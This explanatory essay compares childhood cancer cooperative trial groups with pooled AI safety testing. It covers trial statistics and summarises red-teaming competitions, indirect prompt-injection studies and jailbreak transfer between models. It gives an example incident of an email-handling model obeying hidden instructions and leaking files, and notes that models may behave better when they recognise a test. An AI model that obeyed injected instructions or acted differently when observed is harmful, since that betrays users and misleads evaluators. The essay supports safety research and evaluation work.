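# Pooled safety testing of frontier AI: what childhood cancer research networks can teach competing developers

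## What is a cooperative group, and what might AI developers pool?

In pooled safety testing, several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) combine cases, methods or results to find out how their models can do harm. The companies that would take part are commercial rivals, which makes any such arrangement awkward. Hospitals that treat childhood cancer also compete, but since 1955 they have designed and run clinical trials together through cooperative groups, which are standing networks with one constitution, one data centre and shared rules.

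### The first group

Childhood cancer is rare, making up less than 2% of cancer diagnoses worldwide (Forjaz 2025, *Making the Case for an International Childhood Cancer Data Partnership*), and it includes many different diseases, from leukaemias to tumours of the kidney, muscle, bone and brain. In the mid-1950s, fewer than one in ten children with cancer survived long term. Leukaemia, a cancer of the blood-forming cells, killed most of its patients within about a year. Sidney Farber reported in 1948 that drugs that block folic acid could bring about remissions, but the disease came back. Children who received such drugs between 1948 and 1952 survived a median of eight months, according to *Progress in Childhood Cancer* (O'Leary, Krailo and colleagues 2008), the groups' own account of their history. A second class of drugs raised the median to about a year by the mid-1950s.

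Doctors now had several drugs that worked for a while, and needed to know which to use, at what dose and in what combination. A single hospital saw too few children to find out. An expert panel at the National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, concluded that leukaemia research would move faster if investigators worked as a group, a method that had already worked for Veterans Administration hospitals studying tuberculosis (The ASCO Post, *The Evolution of US Cooperative Group Trials*). In April 1955 Congress gave the institute $5 million for a national chemotherapy programme, and the first group formed as the Acute Leukemia Chemotherapy Cooperative Study Group A (National Cancer Institute, *Where did the Cooperative Groups Go?*, 2022). Eight physicians from eight institutions founded it, including Memorial Hospital in New York, Stanford, and children's hospitals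 in Los Angeles and Washington. Federal money reached the group in 1956.

Its first trial compared the drug 6-mercaptopurine alone with 6-mercaptopurine plus azaserine. The hospitals entered 168 previously untreated patients and later took 30 off the trial because their disease progressed and they needed steroids. The two treatments produced about the same number of remissions, which lasted about equally long. The result was disappointing, but it answered the question, and every member hospital had it at once. By 1958 the institute was supporting 17 cooperative groups, including several for adult cancers.

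### Four groups become one

The leukaemia group widened its work to other tumours and eventually took the name Children's Cancer Group. By 1964 it had placed 1,485 children with newly diagnosed leukaemia on a series of protocols. A protocol is the written plan that every participating site must follow. It sets out who is eligible, what the doctors do, what they measure and how they analyse it. The group had adopted its first constitution by 1967. Denman Hammond, elected chair in 1968, set up an operations centre with data and statistics departments, so it took more than a decade to put all the parts of a cooperative group in place.

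A second large network, the Pediatric Oncology Group, began as the children's division of a mainly adult network in the American Southwest and split off in 1980. Two smaller groups each studied one disease. The National Wilms' Tumor Study Group, for a kidney cancer, first met in 1968, and the Intergroup Rhabdomyosarcoma Study Group, for a cancer of muscle-like tissue, opened its first trial in 1972. According to Lerman's *Children's Oncology Group (COG)*, both groups drew their members from the hospitals of the two large networks because the tumours were so rare. The large networks thus kept separate leaders, budgets and trials but jointly studied diseases that neither could study well alone.

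The leaders of all four met at Chicago's O'Hare Airport in July 1998 to make that collaboration easier. The plan to merge seems to have surprised them. According to The Cancer Letter's *Pediatric Oncology Groups Plan To Merge, Citing Greater Cost Efficiencies, Leverage* (1998), Sharon Murphy, who chaired the Pediatric Oncology Group, wrote the names of the four groups on a blackboard. Around the edge she listed each group's separate dealings with government agencies, patient advocates, drug companies and insurers. Then she drew a box around the four names and asked the others what they thought.

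The leaders stressed their own success most as a reason to merge. William Crist of the rhabdomyosarcoma group pointed out that small groups had been good enough in the early 1970s, when cure rates were low. Showing that a new treatment lifts the cure rate from 80% to 90% takes far more patients. Archie Bleyer, who chaired the Children's Cancer Group, expected a merged group to complete trials in half the time. He also expected it to take on germ cell tumours, retinoblastoma (a cancer of the eye) and histiocytosis, which the groups could not study alone and which together made up about a tenth of childhood cancers. Money was another reason, because the groups were receiving about 60% of what peer reviewers recommended and insurers were putting pressure on the hospital funds that had helped to pay for research.

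The merger was voluntary, as the Children's Oncology Group's *Our History* says, but the groups were under pressure. A federal review had already suggested that the National Cancer Institute, their main funder, might save money by supporting fewer groups. Vita Land of the Pediatric Oncology Group told Oncology NEWS International, in *Four Pediatric Cancer Groups to Merge by 2000*, that the groups preferred to act themselves rather than wait for others to recommend a merger. In the slides *Children's Oncology Group*, Reaman, a later chair of the merged body, answers the question of why the groups merged with "Because we had to!", but also notes that the institute issued no mandate.

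Stephen Carter, a consultant to the drug industry, objected that a company with a promising drug could take it to another group if the first was busy, but would have nowhere else to go if there was only one. Large organisations had also been known to stifle new ideas. Bleyer accepted the point and wanted the new body to build competition between ideas into its internal review.

The Children's Oncology Group began work in 2000. Its planners expected to require each member team to see at least 12 new cases a year and to enrol at least half of its eligible patients in trials, or 35 if that was fewer. The group now has more than 220 member institutions and registers about 9,500 participants a year, according to its *Why Advances in Pediatric Oncology Take Teamwork*.

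### How hospitals compete, and how companies do

Hospitals in a cooperative group compete for patients and the revenue they bring. *Price Spillovers and Specialization in Health Care* (McCarthy and Raval, 2022) starts from the observation that specialty hospitals tend to negotiate higher insurance payments than general hospitals, even for routine procedures of similar quality. Hospitals also compete for prestige. Cincinnati Children's, for example, has publicised its first place in a national ranking for children's cancer care.

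Joint trials can help a hospital compete. *Future vision for the quality assurance of oncology clinical trials* describes how participation raised a hospital's public standing and came to count towards staff promotions. Joint trials can also be a burden. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Barriers to Patient Recruitment and Physician Participation*, Laurence Baker, who chaired a large adult group, complained of competition where there should have been cooperation, and blamed scarce money. One medical centre had left his group in 2003 because it could not afford to run trials that paid $2,000 per patient. Another ranked the group's trials fifth among its priorities, behind trials for drug companies. Another speaker, John Mendelsohn, observed that joint papers have "lots of middle authors" who get little credit in university promotion decisions. Baker doubted that credit was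 the main obstacle and pointed to department heads who wanted their doctors to bring in more clinical income.

Most of these speakers worked in adult oncology, where at most about 5% of patients join trials. When a trial is open, more than half of eligible children join, so rivalry has evidently been less of an obstacle in the children's groups.

Children's hospitals do not usually own the drugs they compare, so they are not commercial rivals over the treatments being tested. If a joint trial finds that treatment A beats treatment B, every hospital can switch to A, and those that had favoured B lose little. An AI developer, however, owns the model being tested. If a shared test finds its model more dangerous than a competitor's, the company could lose customers, and it could lose more while it delays to fix the fault. OpenAI has described this worry about delay, saying that many companies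 believe they cannot take time over safety because a competitor might reach the market first.

In this respect AI developers look more like drug companies than hospitals, and drug companies avoid this sort of comparison. In a review of the cooperative groups, the US National Academies give the example of bevacizumab and cetuximab, two approved drugs for advanced bowel cancer. Doctors did not know which worked better alongside chemotherapy. Neither maker had much reason to pay for a trial that might show its own drug was worse, so a publicly funded group ran it. The history of the children's groups is therefore less encouraging for AI developers than it first seems. Since competing companies are unlikely to merge, the closest parallel is the decades before 2000, when separate organisations with separate budgets ran joint studies.

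### What AI developers could pool

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026, these include the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. For example, a tester might give a model access to a simulated company network and record whether it can break in without help. Red-teaming means trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, for example by disguising a request for a nerve-agent recipe as a scene from a novel.

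An incident is an event in which a model or its safeguards caused harm or failed in a way that could have caused it. For example, a model that handles a firm's email might follow instructions hidden in an incoming message and forward private files to a stranger. If a filter blocked the files before they left the firm, the event would still be an incident, though people would call it a near miss.

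*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a paper mainly about US competition law, lists all three activities among the things developers could do together. The list also includes bolder items, such as sharing computing power and agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. Each of the three activities has a rough counterpart in a cooperative group.

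| AI developers could pool | Hospitals in a cooperative group pool |
|---|---|
| Incident reports: what a model or its safeguards did wrong, and in what circumstances | Adverse-event reports: what harm a patient suffered during or after treatment |
| Red-teaming: attacks by one developer's testers on another's models | Central review: one expert team re-examines every site's samples, scans or results, so that all sites meet the same standard |
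| Safety evaluations: the same tests, run in the same way | Protocols: the same treatment plan, measurements and analysis at every site |

AI incidents are the closest parallel to adverse events in cancer trials. The harms that matter most are often rare or slow to appear, and a site that sees only one case may dismiss it. The Children's Cancer Group found more brain tumours among leukaemia patients whose early protocols had included radiation to the head and methotrexate injected into the spinal fluid. Large adult trials found cancers of the womb lining after treatment with tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug. Likewise, an odd failure in one developer's model could be the first sign of a weakness in every developer's models. But a developer that reports an incident reveals a flaw in its own product to competitors, and perhaps to attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests removing names,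 combining reports and limiting access, so that developers can share details without exposing how their models work.

Red-teaming and central review are a weaker match. In 1978 the pathologist Bruce Beckwith published early results from his review of kidney tumours from the Wilms' tumour trials. By looking at all the tumours together, the group learned to separate those with a good outlook from those with a bad one, and identified two kidney cancers as distinct types. A reviewer like Beckwith applies one standard to everybody's material, while a red-teamer looks for failures nobody has thought of and has no fixed standard to apply. But both are outsiders who do not share the habits of the people who made the first judgement. Felstead gives this as a reason for joint testing, since each developer has its own blind spots. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in a 2025 pilot exercise,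 in which they evaluated each other's models.

Sharing a protocol makes results comparable. An early trial in 113 children with Wilms' tumour compared a single five-day course of the drug actinomycin D with repeated courses over 15 months. Of the children on repeated courses, 86% stayed in complete remission, against 48% of those given a single course. These figures can be compared because the hospitals followed one plan. Scores from two AI developers may not be comparable, because test results depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability.

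Hospitals pooled patients because they had too few, but a developer can run a test on its own model thousands of times. Common evaluations would mainly give developers results they could compare and outsiders could trust. Government bodies from several countries have already run joint tests of AI systems, as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) records.

No published work appears to compare childhood cancer groups with AI developers at any length, so the pairing in the table is original analysis. General calls for cooperation are common. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for information sharing "even among competitors where needed". Writers who want a model from another field have mostly chosen fields other than childhood cancer research. *AI Security Priorities* proposes an information sharing and analysis centre like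 those in cybersecurity, through which firms in an industry exchange reports of threats. A blog essay, *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, uses the drug industry and estimates that half or more of its development spending goes on quality and safety.

The nearest medical precedent is probably the structured review of errors and near misses that Mui, Sittig and Labkoff propose for AI tools in clinics in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026). They model it on morbidity and mortality conferences, where hospital doctors go over cases that went wrong. A single hospital can run such a review, but they suggest that institutions could also learn from each other through shared collections of cases with patients' identities removed.

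## What does pooling cases make it possible to learn?

The number of patients a trial needs depends mainly on how large a difference its doctors hope to find. A few dozen children can be enough to show that a new treatment cures almost twice as many as the old one. If the old treatment already cures nine in ten, the trial may need almost a thousand children, more than most hospitals will see with one kind of cancer in a doctor's whole career.

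### How many children a trial needs

Suppose doctors assign children at random to an old treatment with a survival rate of p₁ or a new one with a survival rate of p₂. The number of children they need in each arm, meaning each of the two treatment groups, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The part in square brackets measures how much results vary by chance. This variation is greatest when survival is 50%, where p(1 − p) is 0.25, and is much smaller at 90% survival, where p(1 − p) is 0.09. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so doctors trying to detect half the difference need roughly four times as many children.

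The constant 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when the treatments are equally good, and 0.84 to a 20% risk of missing a real difference of the expected size. Added together, they require the true difference to be 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of a difference that arises by chance. Solving that condition for n gives the formula. *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* uses the same formula and constants to plan a comparison of medicines from two kinds of seller.

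To tell 80% survival from 90%, the doctors need 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196 children per arm. To tell 90% from 95%, they need 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 432. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* works through an equivalent example, comparing reoperation rates of 5% and 10% after ankle fractures, and gets 433 with a slightly different version of the formula.

| Survival on old and new treatment | Children per arm | One hospital with 10 eligible patients a year | 200 such hospitals |
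|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 75% | 55 | 11 years | 3 weeks |
| 80% and 90% | 196 | 39 years | 10 weeks |
| 90% and 95% | 432 | 86 years | 5 months |
| 95% and 97.5% | 902 | 180 years | 11 months |

These times assume that every eligible child takes part. If only half did, the times would double. Doctors must also wait to see which children survive, and adding hospitals does not shorten that wait.

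In every row of the table, the new treatment halves the death rate. If the old death rate is q, the formula simplifies to about 47/q − 39 children per arm, so each time doctors halve the death rate, showing that they have halved it again takes about twice as many children. Shortly before the children's groups merged, Vita Land told Oncology NEWS International that the cure rate was 70% to 75% for acute lymphocytic leukaemia and 90% for Wilms' tumour. At a 75% cure rate, showing that a new treatment halves the failures takes about 149 children per arm, a little over a third of the number needed for Wilms' tumour.

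The early trials could be small because researchers were looking for large effects. By the formula, 21 children per arm would have been enough to detect the gap between 86% and 48% in the actinomycin D trial, which had 113 children. The first leukaemia trial, which found no difference between its two treatments, is harder to interpret. If its 168 children were split evenly, it could reliably have distinguished a 40% remission rate from a 61% rate, but could easily have missed an improvement of 10 percentage points.

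Doctors can also pool cases over time. Vietti, Land and colleagues (1992), in *Progress Against Childhood-Cancer*, followed more than 7,000 patients through successive trials of the Pediatric Oncology Group between 1976 and 1989. They could compare one trial with the next because the entry rules had stayed the same. A standing group with one database can make such comparisons more easily than hospitals that come together for a single study, because its member hospitals change less.

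### When a test finds nothing

Many of the failures that worry AI developers are so rare that a test may find none. Developers still need to know what failure rates a clean result rules out. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of trials, where a trial is one run of one test. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small.

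By convention, the upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean run would have a 5% chance. Since e⁻³ is about 5%, np equals 3 at this rate, so the bound is 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require drug companies to use it for side effects that did not occur in a drug's trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that the bound is only as reliable as the search for harm behind it. That is a particular problem with AI, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use.

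Suppose five developers each run 6,000 trials on their own models and see no failures. Each developer's bound is 3/6,000, or 1 in 2,000. Pooling the 30,000 clean trials lowers the bound to 1 in 10,000, but this applies to the average failure rate of the five models. The average would be 1 in 10,000 if four models never failed and the fifth failed once in every 2,000 trials. The fifth developer's own tests had already given a bound of 1 in 2,000, so the pooled figure gives its customers no extra assurance.

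An average across models can hide large differences between them. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models on 500 prompts that involved some risk to a child, such as a request for help impersonating an adult the child trusts. The best model responded unacceptably to 2% of the prompts and the worst to 58%.

### When pooling does help

Pooling is more useful when models share a flaw. Suppose all five models have a flaw that appears on average once in 10,000 trials, and each developer runs 6,000 trials. Each developer has a 45% chance of seeing it (1 − e^(−0.6)), but there is a 95% chance that at least one of the five sees it and can warn the others (1 − e⁻³). If only two of the models have the flaw, the chance that at least one of their developers finds it is 70%. If only one has it, the chance is 45% with or without pooling.

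By running 30,000 trials, a developer could have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that appears once in 10,000 trials, and this would be cheaper than negotiating with four competitors. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes another method that a developer could use alone. The researchers measured how likely each prompt was to produce a bad response, and found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows. From a small test, they could forecast failures among up to a thousand times as many prompts. This matters because a one-in-10,000 flaw would appear about 100,000 times in a billion requests.

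Both ways of managing alone are weakened because a developer's trials are rarely independent. A tester who writes 60 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times has run 6,000 trials, but a model that handles one wording safely will probably handle the next one too. Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size. If the trials come in batches of m, and results within a batch have an average correlation of ρ, they divide the total number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies a similar correction to five language models that classified the same software, and estimates that their five answers were worth about 1.6 independent ones.

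If the correlation between rewordings of the same scenario is 0.2, the tester's 6,000 trials are equivalent to only about 288 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 2,000. Rewording each scenario 500 times would give 30,000 trials, equivalent to only about 298 independent ones. If five developers each write 60 different scenarios and reword them 100 times, their 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 1,440 independent ones in the search for a shared flaw. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, but any sizeable correlation leads to the same conclusion. Developers can easily produce more rewordings on their own, so the benefit of pooling is access to each other's ideas for tests.

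### Do models from different developers fail alike?

All this depends on how many flaws the models share. The most direct evidence comes from public competitions in which people attack many models at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with backing from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of simulated jobs, and more than 60,000 succeeded. When the organisers tried successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on the more robust models usually worked on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. The organisers warned of "a risk of correlated failures across different AI systems".

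*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with 13 models. Participants hid instructions in material that a model would read while doing a task, such as an email or a web page. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The organisers picked 2,679 of the successful attacks and reran them on all 13 models and two others.

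Attacks transferred much more often from Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, than to it. The sample contained only 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, but between 44% and 81% of them also worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on it only 1% to 5% of the time. These figures probably overstate how readily attacks transfer on their own, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next.

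Even so, this pattern gives the developer with the most robust model less reason to join a pool of attacks, since it would give its competitors a great deal and get little back. It would still get something, because even 1% of a large collection of attacks may reveal a weakness that its own testers had missed. One participant in the competition submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Pooling helps most in cases like this, where one person's idea exposes a weakness at several companies.

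Similar models seem to be vulnerable to similar attacks. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compares all 380 pairings of 20 models whose weights anyone can download. Jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, never transferred poorly between two highly similar models, though they sometimes transferred well between dissimilar ones too.

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, found much less overlap, even though Google made all the models. Mitra used a program that evolves attacks by trial and error against four generations of Gemma. Between 12% and 34% of the final attacks worked on the generation they had evolved against, but only 1.4% to 7.9% worked on any other. The overlap was lower than in the competition partly because Dziemian and colleagues reran only attacks that had already succeeded, while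 Mitra reran all the final attacks, including failures. People may also find more general weaknesses than an automated search does. Mitra's study was small, with three runs per model, and a small language model judged whether the responses were harmful. A larger model agreed with 74% of the "harmful" verdicts it checked.

Models also make many of the same mistakes on ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel,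 Strüber et al., 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Comparing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and the answer key may have been wrong for some of them. But if the excess is real, every model fails on some problems for a common reason that pairwise comparisons do not reveal.

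*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of the same program failed together far more often than they would have by chance. A few kinds of fault caused most of these shared failures. The experiment tested software engineers' hope that separate teams would make different mistakes, so that the correct versions could outvote a faulty one.

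AI models that write code behave similarly. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tests twelve models on 224 problems. Combining three or five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. The figure was below 30% when one model wrote all the programs, so using different models helps, but only partly.

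### When the models mark the tests

Exchanging test cases is worthwhile for developers because their models share flaws. But developers also use models to grade test results, since there are too many for people to read, and errors that these graders share can hide flaws. If every grader overlooks the same kind of failure, five developers can all report clean results on a flaw that all five models have.

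Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two graders both accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one grader accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to about 2.9%. In tests of 15 downloadable models, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing graders from different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, which in this example would reduce the joint error rate only to 2.2%. In their own data, pairing across families helped slightly with one method of reading the models' internal states and not at all with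 another.

The problem may be worse among the best models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the effective sample size formula, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

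There is a 95% chance that at least one of the five developers encounters the flaw they all share. If graders miss half of its appearances at random, the chance that somebody catches it falls to 78%. If instead there is an even chance that every grader misses this kind of flaw every time, the chance falls to about 48%, and no number of extra trials can raise it above 50%. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker, downloadable models to a panel of six frontier models doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. They also recommend checking judges against a small set of examples with trusted answers, which for a testing network would mean having people grade a sample of the results.

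### Patients and models

Each child enters a trial once and adds information about the disease. Testing one model 6,000 times is more like taking one child's temperature 6,000 times. The developer may learn that model very well and still know little about other models. For a question about frontier models in general, five developers with one model each have a sample of five. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of frontier judges from different providers. At that level of correlation, five models give about as much information as 1.9 independent ones.

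The disease also stays much the same while doctors study it, but developers keep replacing their models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the earliest retirement dates for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which run from June to November 2027 and appear to fall a year after each release. If so, Anthropic released the three versions within five months, which is as long as 200 hospitals would need to enrol children for the trial of 90% against 95% survival. Anthropic also retired Claude Opus 4.1 a year after its release, and OpenAI will shut down the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies.

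A clean result applies only to the version the developer tested. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested two kinds of automated attack on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time on Opus 4.8, 2.7% on Fable 5 and 8.2% on the newer Fable 5.1, and the three models' weak points barely overlapped. Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the rise may partly reflect a better attacker. But a developer that had relied on Fable 5's results as evidence that Fable 5.1 was safe would have taken a serious risk.

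Attacks stay useful longer than clean results do. Dziemian and colleagues ran their collection of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, and 16% worked, compared with 45% on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. An old attack that still works reveals a weakness in the new model, but 6,000 clean trials of the old model don't test the new one. Developers that pooled their work would therefore do better to keep a shared library of test cases and run it on each new version than to add up past results.

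Developers could also copy the cooperative groups more directly by testing a safeguard instead of a model. Hospitals differ in many ways, but each one gives some children the old treatment and some the new, so the differences between hospitals largely cancel out. Similarly, each developer could test its own model with and without a particular safeguard and contribute the difference in failure rates. By the same sample-size formula, showing that a safeguard halves a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 47,000 independent trials with it and 47,000 without. Split among five developers, that is about 9,400 of each per developer. The result would be an average across the five models, so each developer would still have to check that the safeguard worked on its own model.

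## How does a cooperative group run one study across many hospitals?

From 2019 to 2024 the Children's Oncology Group ran a trial called AALL1731 at hospitals in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The children had B-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the most common childhood cancer. All received chemotherapy, and some also received blinatumomab, a drug that turns a patient's immune cells against the leukaemia. Getting from the first discussions to a published result took about eight years.

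### From an idea to a protocol

By the mid-2010s doctors were curing about 90% of children with the disease, but that rate had barely changed for more than a decade. In *Blinatumomab Boosts Chemotherapy as Initial Treatment for Some Kids with ALL*, Phillips quotes the French specialist André Baruchel, who pointed out that most of the drugs had been around since the mid-1970s. Large trials had tried giving more chemotherapy, but according to The ASCO Post, this did not meaningfully improve survival and often led to unacceptable rates of severe or fatal side effects.

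One part of the blinatumomab molecule attaches to a protein on leukaemia cells, and another part attaches to T cells, immune cells that can kill them. US regulators first approved the drug in 2014, for leukaemia that had come back or resisted treatment. When the group's doctors were considering the trial in 2016 and 2017, most of the data came from adults. Rachel Rau, who co-chaired the trial, called it "a bit of a leap" in an interview for *Adding Blinatumomab to Chemo Boosts Survival in Common Pediatric Leukemia, Results Show* (Caffrey, 2024). The children eligible for the trial already did well on chemotherapy, and the group had never used an experimental drug in a trial for them.

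A proposal like this goes first to a disease committee, a standing panel of specialists in one kind of cancer. O'Leary and colleagues trace these committees to Denman Hammond's time as chair. The committee must choose between proposals because a child can usually join only one trial of initial treatment, so two large leukaemia trials would compete for the same patients.

The group then needs the National Cancer Institute to approve an outline of the trial and, later, the full protocol. The institute funded AALL1731 with help from Amgen, which makes the drug, and the St. Baldrick's Foundation, a charity. Amgen had more reason to contribute than a company whose drug is tested against a competitor's. The trial compared chemotherapy plus Amgen's drug with chemotherapy alone, so a good result would enlarge Amgen's market and a poor one would not help a rival.

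Doctors and statisticians write the protocol together, and for leukaemia it can run to more than 160 pages. In AALL1731, children assigned to blinatumomab received it by continuous drip in two separate 28-day courses, at a daily dose of 15 micrograms per square metre of body surface. Hospitals could not use a different dose or schedule in the trial, even if they preferred one.

The planners also had to decide in advance how to judge success. They chose disease-free survival, the time until a child relapses, develops a second cancer or dies. Setting the main measure beforehand stops researchers from picking whichever measure looks best at the end.

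An ethics board must approve the protocol before any patient joins. The National Cancer Institute runs a central board for children's trials. *Landmark Phase III Trial Results Show Blincyto Plus Chemotherapy Boosts Three-Year Survival* (James, 2024) reports that both this board and the hospitals' local boards approved AALL1731. If the group later makes a significant change to a protocol, hospitals in the United States have 90 days to get an ethics board's decision, and hospitals abroad have 120. These deadlines limit how long hospitals can treat patients under different versions of the protocol.

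### Sorting the children into groups

The first hospitals began enrolling children in the summer of 2019. Children were eligible if they were at least 1 and under 10 and had a white-cell count below 50,000 per microlitre of blood. Doctors call this standard-risk disease, and about 60% of children with B-cell leukaemia have it. To enrol a child, a hospital obtains a guardian's written consent and registers the child in a shared computer system, which issues a study number. The hospitals eventually enrolled 4,264 children.

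All the children began with the same three chemotherapy drugs. Doctors then looked at the genetic features of the leukaemia and measured how much of it remained. They can detect less than one leukaemia cell in 10,000, an amount far too small to see under a microscope. OncLive's *Blinatumomab Plus Chemo Increases DFS Rates in Standard-Risk Pediatric B-ALL* (2024) explains how the results determined each child's treatment.

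| Risk of relapse after the first tests | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Favourable | Chemotherapy alone |
| Average, and a more sensitive test finds no leukaemia (about one in five) | Chemotherapy alone |
| Average, all others | Random assignment |
| High, with leukaemia below 0.1% of cells after the next phase of treatment | Random assignment |
| High, with 0.1% or more | Chemotherapy plus blinatumomab |

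Chemotherapy was very likely to cure the children in the first two rows, so blinatumomab could do little for them. Children in the last row received it without random assignment because regulators had already approved it for patients with that much remaining disease. The trial therefore compared treatments only in children for whom doctors did not know which was better.

If one hospital measured remaining leukaemia differently from another, similar children could end up in different rows of the table. Cooperative groups guard against this with central review. According to the National Cancer Institute's *NCI Guidelines for Auditing Clinical Trials* (2025), central committees may check pathology, radiotherapy, surgery, scans and the use of experimental drugs. Auditors do not fault a hospital if central review later shows that a child was ineligible, so doctors who enrol patients in good faith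 have no reason to resent the check.

Random assignment keeps doctors from choosing which treatment each child gets. A doctor who could choose might give the new drug to the sickest patients, or to those most likely to do well, and either would distort the comparison. AALL1731 randomized patients separately within three sets: those at average risk without Down's syndrome, those at average risk with it, and those at high risk. This kept the two treatment groups similar in the features most likely to affect relapse.

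By June 2024, 1,440 of the 2,245 eligible children (about 64%) had been randomly assigned to a treatment group. Most of the others presumably had parents or doctors who preferred to choose the treatment themselves. *Blinatumomab in Standard-Risk B-Cell Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia in Children* (the trial's paper, by Gupta, Rau, Kairalla and colleagues, 2024) reports 722 children in the chemotherapy group and 718 in the blinatumomab group.

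### Reporting harm

Doctors in cancer trials grade each adverse event from 1 to 5. Grade 1 is mild, grade 3 is severe, grade 4 is life-threatening and grade 5 is fatal. A common scale lets the data centre combine reports from doctors at different hospitals, who might otherwise use a word like "serious" differently.

The best-known danger of blinatumomab is cytokine release syndrome, an immune overreaction that can look like sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It reached grade 3 or higher in only 0.3% of first cycles. Infections were a larger problem. Among children at average risk, 14.8% of those given blinatumomab had sepsis or a catheter-related infection of at least grade 3, compared with 5.1% of those on chemotherapy alone. These percentages correspond to about 52 and 19 children, spread across a network of more than 200 hospitals, so few doctors would have seen enough cases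 to notice a pattern.

Most of the extra infections also came during the chemotherapy that followed blinatumomab. A doctor treating one of these children could easily have blamed the chemotherapy, which causes such infections on its own. Rau suggested that the cause might be the loss of B cells, healthy immune cells that blinatumomab destroys along with the leukaemia. The group could link the infections to blinatumomab because it followed the children long after they stopped receiving the drug and compared them with children who never received it.

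Hospitals record routine side effects on the trial's standard forms, but they must report some serious ones much faster. US drug regulations give a trial's sponsor 15 calendar days to tell the Food and Drug Administration about a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused. If the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor has seven days. When a report is relevant to other sites, the group notifies them, and each has up to 90 days to inform its ethics board.

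Auditors count a late or missing report of this kind as a major fault. They can also fault a hospital that repeatedly reports too much, because many trivial reports make the important ones harder to find. AI developers that shared incidents would have the same problem, and they could easily copy the hospitals' use of an agreed severity scale.

### Ending random assignment early

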